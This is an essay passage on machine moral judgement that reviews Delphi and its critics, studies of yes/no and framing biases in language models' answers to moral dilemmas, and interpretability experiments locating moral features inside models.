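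*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) takes its rationale from Rawls. In 1951, two decades before his best-known account of reflective equilibrium, Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics" in which a philosopher would present many cases to many people and look for patterns in their judgments that reveal their underlying morals. Rawls never carried this out, and the Delphi team thought that crowdsourcing and neural networks now made it possible.

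The researchers had two reasons for having the system learn patterns from examples instead of programming in moral rules. Machines are bad at applying abstract rules when the rules conflict, as they do when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. Using a large collection of other people's judgments also reduces the influence of the researchers' own moral views, though they admit some influence remains.

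The examples came from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments compiled from four existing datasets. Most of the people who supplied them were educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Rawls wanted considered judgments, whereas crowdworkers label short snippets for pay.

On examples it had not seen in training, Delphi had an accuracy of 92.8 percent, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4, which was given no examples. Human raters found 91.2 percent of Delphi's free-form answers and 94.3 percent of its yes-or-no answers plausible, and the 92.8 percent is the average of the two. When sorting situations as good, bad or discretionary, Delphi matched the labels 80.4 percent of the time. It did much worse on dilemmas that Nie and colleagues took from cognitive science. They sorted these by whether most people answered yes, most answered no or opinion was divided,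 and Delphi agreed with people only 22.6 percent of the time.

Delphi made some mistakes that people would almost never make. It labelled practising drums "okay" at 12:00 or 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. Torturing a cat was "okay" if others don't see it, and so was performing genocide "if it creates jobs". These verdicts suggest that the model had at least partly learned which phrases usually accompany approval, rather than a principle about cruelty or killing.

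Jiang and colleagues also combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities and checked whether Delphi affirmed that each group has each right. It did not in 1.3 percent of cases, most often for poor and homeless people and for people from places such as North Korea. When the wording changed from "have the right" to "should have the right", the failure rate fell to 0.2 percent. The first wording can be read as a question about how the world is, so some of those failures may be accurate descriptions of injustice.

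### The dispute over Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, raised several objections to Delphi within weeks of its release. Some concern the data. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible health advice but not a moral judgment. A model that learns from a mixture of the two can't reveal what is distinctive about morality.

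Their main objection is that Delphi is prescriptive, although its makers called it descriptive. They argue that a system that answers any situation with a judgment such as "it's wrong" is telling its user what to do, whereas a survey describes what people think. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that the World Values Survey has also reported common moral opinions for decades without endorsing them. Going from "most people think so" to "everyone should think so" takes further argument, which they said they do not offer.

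The reply is right about what Delphi's output can establish, but Talat and colleagues have a point about its form. Unlike a survey report, Delphi's answers don't name a population or give percentages. The 2025 article describes Delphi more carefully, as a system trained to predict the moral judgments of participants in the United States.

The two sides also disagree about what the average of many people's moral judgments can show. Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the mean of their guesses was very close to the real weight. They argue that treating morality the same way is a category error, because anyone can check an ox's weight but morality has no such answer. They consider discrimination against Roma people unethical, for example, even though it has majority support in some parts of Europe. Jiang and colleagues reply that someone who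 believes in objective moral truths could expect many people's judgments to converge on them, just as many guesses converge on the number of marbles in a jar. They don't take a side on whether such truths exist.

But even if they do exist, averaging removes only some kinds of error. Suppose each person's judgment equals the truth plus a personal error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, plus an error b that everybody shares. As the number of people grows, the personal errors cancel out and the average approaches the truth plus b. Prejudices are often shared, so asking a million people instead of a thousand would not remove them.

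Talat and colleagues also argue that a model built from conflicting judgments must contradict itself. The reply to this objection is stronger, since reflective equilibrium also starts from conflicting judgments. But Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in the way philosophers' methods require.

Finally, Talat and colleagues point out that moral views change through debate. Americans once widely accepted slavery, and those who opposed it disagreed with the average view. Delphi gives verdicts without reasons, so someone who disagrees with it has no argument to respond to. Sharadin (2024), in *Morality first?*, makes the same complaint about opaque moral classifiers in general. This is a serious drawback for anyone looking for principles, because a system with billions of hidden weights may predict people's judgments without clarifying the principles behind them.

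Delphi's makers addressed part of this problem by adding rules, in line with Rawls's later view that moral theory has to "work from both ends", from principles as well as from cases. Their hybrid system generates parts and paraphrases of a situation and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts from ten rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A program then looks for the set of verdicts that best satisfies the logical constraints between them. Delphi alone gave a neutral verdict on "mass genocide for greater good", while the hybrid gave a negative one. A user can trace which rules and which parts of the description led to the hybrid's verdict.

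The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7 percent higher than Delphi's on hostile test cases but 2.0 percent lower on the Norm Bank. The hybrid is a small model of one half of reflective equilibrium, since its rules can overturn verdicts but verdicts never change the rules.

### From what people think to what is right

David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality tend to slip from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the step. The gap matters here because every result so far is about what people think. An argument from such results to a moral conclusion needs at least one premise that machine learning can't supply. The most direct argument runs as follows:

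1. A principle predicts people's judgments across many cases, including new ones.
2. No equally simple principle predicts them as well.
3. People's judgments about cases are a fairly reliable guide to what is right.
4. So there is some reason to think that the principle is right.

A method such as scientific regret minimization can support the first two claims, but it doesn't show whether human judgment is a reliable guide to what is right. In the Moral Machine, a formula that fits people's choices well includes a preference for saving athletes over large people, but hardly any moral philosopher would conclude that athletes' lives matter more.

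A defender of the argument could restrict it to considered judgments, which choices on a website are unlikely to be. Researchers could collect better judgments by giving people time, facts and a chance to reconsider, and then fit a formula to them. If the preference for athletes disappeared, that would be some evidence that the restriction works. But a prejudice can survive calm reflection, as the history of slavery shows.

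Sharadin compares a machine that can weigh things with one that can be trained to hold any view about what they weigh. Sharadin is criticizing training on human feedback, but the comparison also applies to a formula fitted to human verdicts. The formula is accurate if the people who gave the verdicts are good judges, and otherwise it repeats their mistakes.

The same kind of evidence can be used against an intuition. A debunking argument tries to show that a judgment has a cause unconnected to its truth. Greene's case against the footbridge intuition can be put like this:

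1. People judge pushing the man to be worse than diverting the trolley because pushing takes personal force.
2. Whether a killing takes personal force makes no moral difference.
3. A judgment that depends on a morally irrelevant feature is poor evidence of what is right.
4. So the judgment against pushing is poor evidence for theories that forbid it.

The opening claim is empirical, and large sets of varied cases are a good way to test it. The looping-track results suggest that it is incomplete, since people also seem to care whether a death is a means. This makes the debunker's job harder, because many people will agree that the use of one's muscles is morally irrelevant, but many deontologists think that using a person as a means is one of the most morally relevant features an act can have. No dataset could settle this disagreement, because calling a feature irrelevant is a moral judgment.

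Debunking arguments are therefore most convincing when the people who made a judgment would themselves reject its cause, and the three Moral Machine patterns differ in this respect. Most people who withheld the benefit of the doubt from large pedestrians would presumably be embarrassed to learn that they had, and would not defend body size as a reason. The explanation for leniency towards children gives that judgment some support. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, the law also tends to excuse children because they may not know that they are doing wrong. Agrawal and colleagues interpret the treatment of criminals as dehumanization, but someone who believes that wrongdoers forfeit some of their claims to protection could defend it.

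### Overfitting

A theory can fit people's verdicts too well if some of those verdicts are mistaken. Statisticians call a model overfitted when it has so many adjustable parts that it fits the accidents of its data as well as the real pattern, and so predicts new cases badly. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Timothy Williamson argues that philosophers risk overfitting by treating verdicts on cases as data and complicating a theory until it fits them all. Many verdicts come from heuristics, quick mental rules that usually work but sometimes fail, so a theory that fits every verdict will also fit the mistaken ones. Williamson recommends giving more weight to simplicity, even if a good theory then conflicts with some verdicts that seem obvious.

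His main examples are not from ethics, but the warning applies there too. Thomson tightened the notion of "means" in her principle about redirecting threats after she thought of the wobbling handrail. Each such repair may bring the principle closer to the truth, or it may accommodate a quirk of human psychology. A utilitarian who accepts pushing the man off the footbridge, however wrong it seems, can claim to be resisting overfitting. But simplicity alone doesn't justify that, because a theory can also be so simple that its defenders have to dismiss correct verdicts as errors.

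The standard protection against overfitting in machine learning is to test a model on data that was not used to fit it. In moral theory this protection is only partial, because the held-out judgments come from the same kind of people as the rest. A heuristic that misleads people in the first set will also mislead them in the second, so a formula that includes the mistake will do better on the test than one that leaves it out. Scientific regret minimization has the same limit, since it filters out noise but keeps people's real tendencies, including the biases they share.

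Researchers would do better if they knew where moral heuristics fail. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) offer a way to think about this in *Bounded Morality*, which treats moral reasoning as a computation with limited resources. An agent can use those resources for breadth, by distinguishing more of the people and interactions involved, or for depth, by following the consequences further into the future. On their view, ethical theories are efficient strategies for different kinds of situation rather than rival accounts of the truth. For instance, a flat rule against pushing people off bridges might be an excellent strategy for someone who has two seconds to decide and can't be sure that a body will stop a trolley, but it could give the wrong answer in a philosopher's example, where the outcome is certain. Kanwal and colleagues also warn that AI systems trained to imitate human judgments may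 copy the limits of human reasoning.

They measure how far a strategy falls short by comparing it with an ideal agent that represents everyone affected and follows all the consequences. In their model, the ideal agent maximizes a sum of welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less. They assume this objective without arguing for it. A deontologist would object that adopting it already assumes the rule against pushing is at best a useful shortcut.

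## Could a model's own moral judgments count as evidence?

Collecting more human verdicts won't remove the mistakes that most people share, but verdicts from a source prone to different mistakes might help. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* presents language models as a possible source of such verdicts.

### The case for artificial intuitions

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

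1. Irrelevant factors and conceptual misunderstandings often sway people's verdicts on thought experiments.
2. The more such things sway a verdict, the weaker it is as evidence.
3. Language models could soon overcome both problems.
4. So models' verdicts could become better evidence than people's.

On this argument, when models disagreed with people about careless consent, the models may have been right and the people confused.

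A model that answered "permissible" to every question would be unaffected by changes in wording and order, but its verdicts would be worthless. So the argument also needs the premise that a model without these human failings would tend to give correct answers.

The paper reports an experiment on free will and determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone in such a world could act freely or deserve blame. Surveys on this question are hard to interpret because some participants may wrongly take determinism to mean that people's decisions make no difference to what happens. In a deterministic world, decisions can still be among the causes of later events. In the experiment, models understood the scenarios better than people did, especially the deterministic ones. But the models' verdicts still depended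 heavily on the framing and order of the questions, which should be irrelevant, and the paper concludes that they are not yet reliable sources of philosophical intuitions.

### Answering "no" twice

404 Media uses a pair of questions like these to illustrate how language models respond to moral dilemmas. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Would you leave the call to help? Would you stay on the call instead of helping? Answering "no" to both makes no sense.

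The example comes from coverage of a study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2024), *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They first gave 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to several models. In nine, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did in the group problems, and favoured inaction more than people did in the moral dilemmas.

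In a second study, with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. People showed no such bias. A third study, with 491 participants and everyday conflicts from Reddit, had the same results.

Whether a preference for inaction is a fault depends partly on one's moral theory. If the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to aid, as Foot thought, doing nothing is sometimes right even when acting would save more people. But the models favoured inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, and Foot's distinction can't justify that. The tendency to answer "no" is a fault on any theory, because the wording of a question doesn't change whether an act is right.

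Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to post-training. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, a version fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which learned from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases. This is a debunking explanation like the one Greene offered for the footbridge intuition. If a model recommends inaction because its developer wanted a cautious product, its recommendation is weak evidence that inaction is right. But further training might remove biases that earlier training introduced, which gives some reason to hope that later models could do better.

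### What a yes or no contains

The models in that study are now old, but the problem has persisted in newer ones. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty established dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, about 1.35 million times in all. Each dilemma has one option that produces more good at the cost of a sacrifice or a broken rule. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses this option when doing so takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then

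stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and bias = p₊ − p₋.

The stance and the bias both range from −1 to 1. If a model firmly favours the option, it has a probability close to 1 of endorsing it whether that requires a "yes" or a "no", so the stance is close to 1 and the bias is close to 0. If it endorses the option 5 percent of the time when doing so requires a "yes" and 96 percent of the time when doing so requires a "no", the stance is 0.01 and the bias is −0.91. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, also had an average bias of −0.91.

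A bias toward answering "no" can come from the word itself, from its position in the list of options, or from a reluctance to affirm things. Huang also varied the order of the options and found that the word accounted for −0.70 of Sonnet's bias and the position for −0.21. When neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no", and each label meant approval as often as disapproval, the model showed no clear preference for affirming or denying.

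GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a bias of only −0.08 on the yes-or-no questions and would have passed an ordinary check. With neutral labels, it showed a strong preference (+0.42) for affirming whatever the question proposed, so it leaned towards approving when Huang asked whether it approved and towards opposing when he asked whether it opposed. A bias against the word "yes" can hide this preference in yes-or-no questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

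These biases have the most influence on difficult cases. Huang had the models rate each option on numerical scales as well, which gives a measure θ of how strongly a model favours the option, from −1 to 1. The yes-or-no answers roughly followed

p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s)) and p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s)),

where m is the strength of the bias and s is how gradually the answer changes as θ rises. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.1. In a clear case with θ = 0.8, the model endorses the option more than 99 percent of the time in both wordings. When θ = 0, it does so 88 percent of the time in one wording and 12 percent in the other. A model can therefore look unbiased simply because the test cases are easy for it. Gemini 3 Flash had little overall bias, but it was close to undecided on only three of 18 dilemmas, and the fitted formula suggested two large biases pulling in opposite directions.

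Huang also tried a better way of asking, which was to let the models state in their own words what they would do. Two other models, from different developers, then classified the answers. Both found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of about 23,000 answers, and they never disagreed about which option such an answer favoured. These decisions matched the numerical ratings well, with a typical correlation of .87. Much of the instability therefore comes from the answer format, and most models have a fairly steady stance on these dilemmas. But the dilemmas are well known and Huang never changed the stories, so the models might be less steady on new ones.

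### When a verdict ought to change

A model can be right to change its verdict when the details of a case change. Smuggling medicine for your own child, for example, may be more defensible than smuggling it for a stranger. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) added three kinds of detail to 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule: explicit mention of the good consequences, a vivid description of the suffering, or a close relationship between the agent and the person in need. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Consequences had the largest effect on most models, while relationships had the largest effect on the 132 people in a small survey.

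Many utilitarians would call favouring one's family a bias, while many of their opponents think we have special duties to the people close to us. So a researcher who screens out models for this "bias" has already taken a side, and can't then use the remaining models' verdicts as independent support for utilitarianism. It is safer to test for changes in judgment that nobody would defend. For example, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that incidental emotional context can shift models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases (as reported in Zhu and Lazar, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, 2026).

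Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for outright contradictions. They wrote four scenarios, such as one about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three each in the spirit of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They gave the prompts to three small models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Gemini agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, a notation with symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permissible. The researchers then compared, in pairs, each model's three answers to the same scenario under the same theory.

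They report contradiction rates of up to 78 percent. The highest rate was for the dementia scenario with deontological prompts, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and theories, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18 percent.

Even 18 percent may be too high, because some of these conflicts are doubtful. In one of Llama's answers about the mother with dementia, whether the choice is right depends on motivations and consequences. In another, it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her. Both could be true, and Nokhiz and colleagues conclude only that the two statements "do not completely align".

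The prompts also argue for opposite sides. In the utilitarian version of a scenario about library funding, one prompt says that money for small branches would do far more good than money for busy ones, and another says that spreading the money evenly would reduce library use across the city. Llama's answer to the first prompt favoured the small branches, while its answer to the second allowed that favouring the busy ones might be justifiable. A good utilitarian would also change their mind if told that the consequences were different, so the study is better evidence that small models go along with whatever a prompt asserts than that they contradict themselves about the same facts.

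### Steady preferences and second thoughts

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, measured the consistency of models' moral choices with a test from economics. If a shopper can afford both tea and coffee on two days, and picks tea on one and coffee on the other, no fixed preference between them explains both choices. The test extends this idea to long chains of choices. Seror asked 39 models five questions, including whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose from 100 combinations of answers, and the combinations changed from round to round.

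Seven models were more consistent than 95 percent of simulated random choosers. About two would be expected to pass this test by luck, so the result is some evidence of stable preferences, but most of the models failed. All seven date from 2024, and one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, is tiny even for that year. Its success illustrates Seror's warning that consistent answers don't show moral understanding.

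Models change few of their verdicts when given more time to reason. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning on and off (or, for Gemini, set to a minimum). Between 1 and 9 percent of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. The ethical theory a model named as its basis changed more often, in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios. When only the theory changes, it may have had little to do with the verdict. However, the models differed greatly in how much they reasoned, from an average of 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Reasoning also didn't clearly remove biases. In Huang's experiments, it greatly weakened several models' preferences for certain words and positions, but GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirming only fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

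### Evidence of competence

Zhu and Lazar think pessimism about models' moral reasoning has gone too far. Their main target is MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark in which philosophers wrote a list of 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis of each moral dilemma. A typical criterion is whether the answer identifies everyone the decision affects. When models wrote free-form answers, the best met only around 60 to 75 percent of the criteria.

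Zhu and Lazar argue that this comparison is unfair because the philosophers had to list everything relevant and the models didn't. They therefore asked models to list criteria too. In a sample of 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89.0 percent of the philosophers' criteria, GPT-5.4's covered 88.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's covered 83.6 percent. Across 11 models, in cases chosen to favour the philosophers, 5,748 points appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 appeared only in the philosophers'.

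This is good evidence that models can identify morally relevant considerations, but much weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Llama 3.1 8B, which did badly in *Incoherent by Design?*, covered 86.2 percent of the philosophers' criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a small model can nearly match the best ones, the task probably depends more on knowing what people usually bring up than on good judgment. Many of the models' extra points are also general advice about reasoning well, such as connecting one's reasons to one's conclusion. On harm, benefit and other consequences, the models and the philosophers were almost even.

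Zhu and Lazar found that 44 percent of the criteria philosophers wrote for MoReBench were narrower than its instructions allowed. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote them, the average score for 13 models' original free-form answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of that increase was inevitable, since more general criteria are easier to meet. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that nobody has scored people on the same free-form task, so it is unclear whether even the original scores were below human level. They also accept that checking criteria one by one can't establish whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons.

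The moral reasons a model gives may not always guide its choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI judges sort more than 600 answers from 13 models by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through respect for rules, to abstract principles. The judges placed 86 percent of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20 percent for people, and the average stage hardly varied across six very different dilemmas. This alone is weak evidence of empty rhetoric, because a thoughtful person might also apply the same principles everywhere. More worryingly, some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-minded reasons and then chose an action that fitted a lower stage. Readers may not notice the mismatch. In another study that Maier mentioned to Dolan, people rated models'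 moral advice slightly higher than an expert ethicist's. Maier did not take this to show that the advice was sounder.

### Steadier but no more accurate

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) shows how training models to give more stable verdicts can go wrong. The researchers wanted to improve the moral judgment of a small version of Google's Gemma 4 by rewarding good arguments. A larger model took dilemmas from four classic novels, and a logic program kept the 156 in which the character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The small model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from each of five ethical perspectives. It then compared its own answers in pairs, in both orders, and the training reinforced the ones it judged to be better argued.

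The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. When it preferred the same argument whichever order the two appeared in, its choice matched people's 78.5 percent of the time, and 93.3 percent where people had a strong preference. The researchers then tested the trained model on other kinds of moral questions and compared it with the untrained model given four carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

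| | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Takes the narrator's side whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | |

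The training made the model more decisive. Its answers used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. But it was no better at resisting a one-sided story, it accepted users' assumptions more readily, and it did slightly worse on the fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to reach a verdict will use the easiest premise, which is the one in the prompt. The four examples had a similar effect. They produced the steadiest verdicts, but they also made the model accept users' framing most often by far.

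Stable verdicts guarantee little about a model's accuracy. Suppose each question has two possible answers, one of them correct. If a model's verdict changes when the options swap places, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. A model that changes its verdict in 14.3 percent of pairs must therefore be wrong at least 7 percent of the time. It could be wrong up to 93 percent of the time, because both verdicts in a stable pair may be mistaken. With greater stability, the range of possible error rates widens, and a model that changes its verdict in 6.6 percent of pairs could be wrong anywhere from 3 to 97 percent of the time.

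The researchers used only one small model and trained it once in each setup, although two variants of the training both made it steadier without making it more accurate. Picking the moral of a fable is also partly a test of reading comprehension, so the drop of 3.1 points is weak evidence of worse moral judgment. The experiment does show that a model can become much steadier without any sign of better judgment.

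### What a model would have to show

A model's verdict that an act is wrong is evidence only if the model is more likely to give that verdict when the act is wrong than when it isn't. Suppose a philosopher thinks it equally likely that pushing the man in the footbridge case is wrong and that it isn't, and a model classifies 90 percent of wrong acts as wrong, along with 30 percent of acts that aren't. If the model classifies pushing as wrong, the philosopher should become 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent confident that it is. But if the model classifies 90 percent of acts as wrong whether or not they are, its verdict shouldn't change the philosopher's confidence.

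Some of the conditions for treating a model's moral judgments as evidence are fairly easy to test. Its verdict should stay the same when the wording, labels and order change, even when the model is nearly undecided. The model should be able to explain the case correctly and should reject a false or one-sided premise in the question. Its verdict should change when the facts change in a way that everyone agrees is relevant. If the model gives a reason for its verdict, removing that reason from the case should affect the verdict. No model has yet passed all of these tests, though Huang's results suggest that models that answer in their own words could pass the first.

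Accuracy is much harder to establish. Someone can test a new thermometer in ice water because they already know the temperature. The moral equivalent would be cases that nearly everyone agrees on after careful thought, such as torturing a child for fun. A model that got these wrong would be useless, but getting them right is little reason to trust it on the footbridge case, just as a thermometer that works at freezing point may fail in an oven. Disputed cases have no agreed answer to check the model against. Models are also trained on a great deal of human writing about both kinds of case, so a correct answer may not come from independent judgment.

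An artificial intuition can be useful without meeting these standards. If a model consistently gives a surprising verdict, a philosopher can look for a consideration that would justify it and assess that consideration directly. The model's unreliability would not weaken a good argument found this way. The long lists of considerations in Zhu and Lazar's study could be useful in the same way, since a reader can judge whether each point is relevant without trusting the model that produced it.

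### Judgment without feeling

Some philosophers would reject artificial intuitions however well models did on such tests. They could say that a language model has never been in pain, lost a friend or had to live with a decision. They could argue that because it has nothing at stake, it can't grasp what makes cruelty bad, and its verdicts are only words. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) makes a related argument that a morally responsible agent has to make commitments and act on thoughts that are about the world in their own right. Keshet argues that a model's outputs depend on probabilities learned from data, and that any meaning they seem to have comes from elsewhere.

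One can accept all of this and still treat a model's verdicts as evidence. A thermometer isn't responsible for its readings and can't feel cold, but its readings are evidence of the temperature because they vary with it. Having nothing at stake can be an advantage. Judges recuse themselves from cases in which they have an interest, and Rawls requires considered judgments to be disinterested too. Feelings can also mislead, as Greene and Singer think they do in the footbridge case.

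A model's moral verdicts are comparable to thermometer readings only if there is something for them to vary with. If some acts are wrong whatever anyone feels about them, a machine without feelings could in principle detect wrongness, much as a colour-blind person can identify red with a light meter. But someone who could see red had to work out which readings correspond to it, and a model likewise relies on people who have suffered to describe what suffering is like. Philosophers in the tradition of Hume go further and hold that moral judgments express or depend on human feelings. If they are right, a model's verdict on the push can at most predict what people would feel about it after careful reflection.

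## What can a model's internal workings show about moral concepts?

A model might call pushing the man off the footbridge wrong because the push harms him, because it breaks some norm, or because the word "morally" in the question makes certain answers more likely. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone. When a model's weights are public, they can record and change the computation that leads from the question to the answer.

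### Reading a direction and changing it

At every token, each layer of a model produces a hidden state, a list of typically several thousand numbers that the next layer works on. To train a probe for moral wrongness, a researcher collects sentences that people have labelled as describing wrong or acceptable acts, runs them through the model without changing its weights, and records the hidden state h at one layer. The probe consists of a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b. It estimates

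P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. An optimization procedure adjusts w and b until the estimates fit the labels, and the researcher tests the probe on new sentences.

The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible hidden states. Moving a hidden state along this direction raises the probe's estimate, while moving it at right angles leaves the estimate unchanged. A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average hidden state for acceptable acts from the average for wrong ones.

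Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the hidden state h along the probe's direction w. In steering, they add the direction, replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. They can also remove it, replacing h with h − (w·h)w if w has length 1, so that the probe gives every sentence the same score. If the model's verdicts change, something along that direction affects them. If they don't, the model may ignore the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere.

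### Views that such experiments could touch

The psychologist Elliot Turiel thought that moral judgment was a separate domain. People treat moral violations as more serious than breaches of convention, and as wrong even when an authority permits them. Jonathan Haidt, Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich instead see moral judgment as one use of a general capacity for judging conduct.

A second dispute is about the content of morality. Moral foundations theory divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that perceived harm underlies all of them.

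Philosophers also disagree about how far apart their theories are. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend but seem to reason differently. The Kantian refuses because deception treats a person merely as a means, and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of several rival theories converge.

### Theft, bad manners and the word "morally"

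A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about morality, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A model component that affects the answer could be responding to any of these. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) separated these three possibilities in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

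The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only a few tokens. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. A second group involves prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), aesthetics or the quality of evidence. A third group describes things, such as a harvest, without judging anyone. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 that the raters understood as intended. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

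The researchers studied attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. They ran the worse version of a pair through the model but copied the output of one head from the better version. If mocking the child now looked more acceptable to the model, that head carried part of the difference between the two verdicts. They did this for every head and turned the effects into shares:

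share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effects| over all heads.

Shares are needed because moral prompts increase almost every head's effect. A simpler test that compared raw effects on moral and neutral pairs would have classified 442 of the 512 heads in the smallest Llama model as "moral".

Liga and colleagues had already used a separate set of moral pairs to pick the ten heads in each model most associated with moral answers. On the new pairs, they divided these heads' share for moral pairs by their share for pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 1.00 (97.5 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had chosen in advance to count as no meaningful preference for moral content. The heads weren't just detecting the word "morally", since without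 it their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

The models also depended on these heads. Disabling them removed a median of 23 percent of the preference for the better version in moral pairs and 28 percent in pairs about other norms. On 400 everyday scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark, disabling them removed 37 to 39 percent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while disabling random heads removed 1 to 3 percent.

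Even "normative judgment" may be too narrow a name for what these heads do. Without the cue word, they accounted for as large a share in cases of winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is being judged, as in cases of breaking a norm.

The models still distinguished between the standards. When given a phrase followed by "is a matter of", the standard they rated most likely to come next matched the human raters' choice 81 to 92 percent of the time. In seven of the eight smallest models, removing the direction associated with moral words, or swapping it for another standard's, weakened the preference in moral pairs by 2 to 11 percent and affected other pairs less or not at all. The direction therefore has an effect specific to morality, but it is much smaller than the effect of the shared heads.

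The results are strongest for verdicts expressed in words like "good" and "wrong". When the models instead chose between "Option A" and "Option B", disabling the ten heads did more damage than disabling any random set in only about half the models. The phrases were also short, and a long dilemma might require other components.

### Are there moral foundations inside the models?

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports experiments on 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers took published vignettes for five moral foundations, used a language model to expand each set to about 200, and computed a direction for each foundation. They then tested the directions on human-labelled Reddit posts. In all seven base models, all five directions separated relevant posts from comparison posts, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The structure therefore comes from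 pretraining. Post-training strengthened some of these separations and weakened others.

Steering a model by adding the direction for a foundation also raised its score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The increase was roughly proportional to the steering strength. The researchers interpret their results as support for moral pluralism over the view that all morality reduces to harm.

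That inference is premature because the researchers supplied the five categories. Probes could probably also separate wrongs committed indoors from wrongs committed outdoors, but that wouldn't show that morality has an indoor foundation. Schein and Gray can also accept that models distinguish betrayal from cruelty, since harms differ in who suffers them and how.

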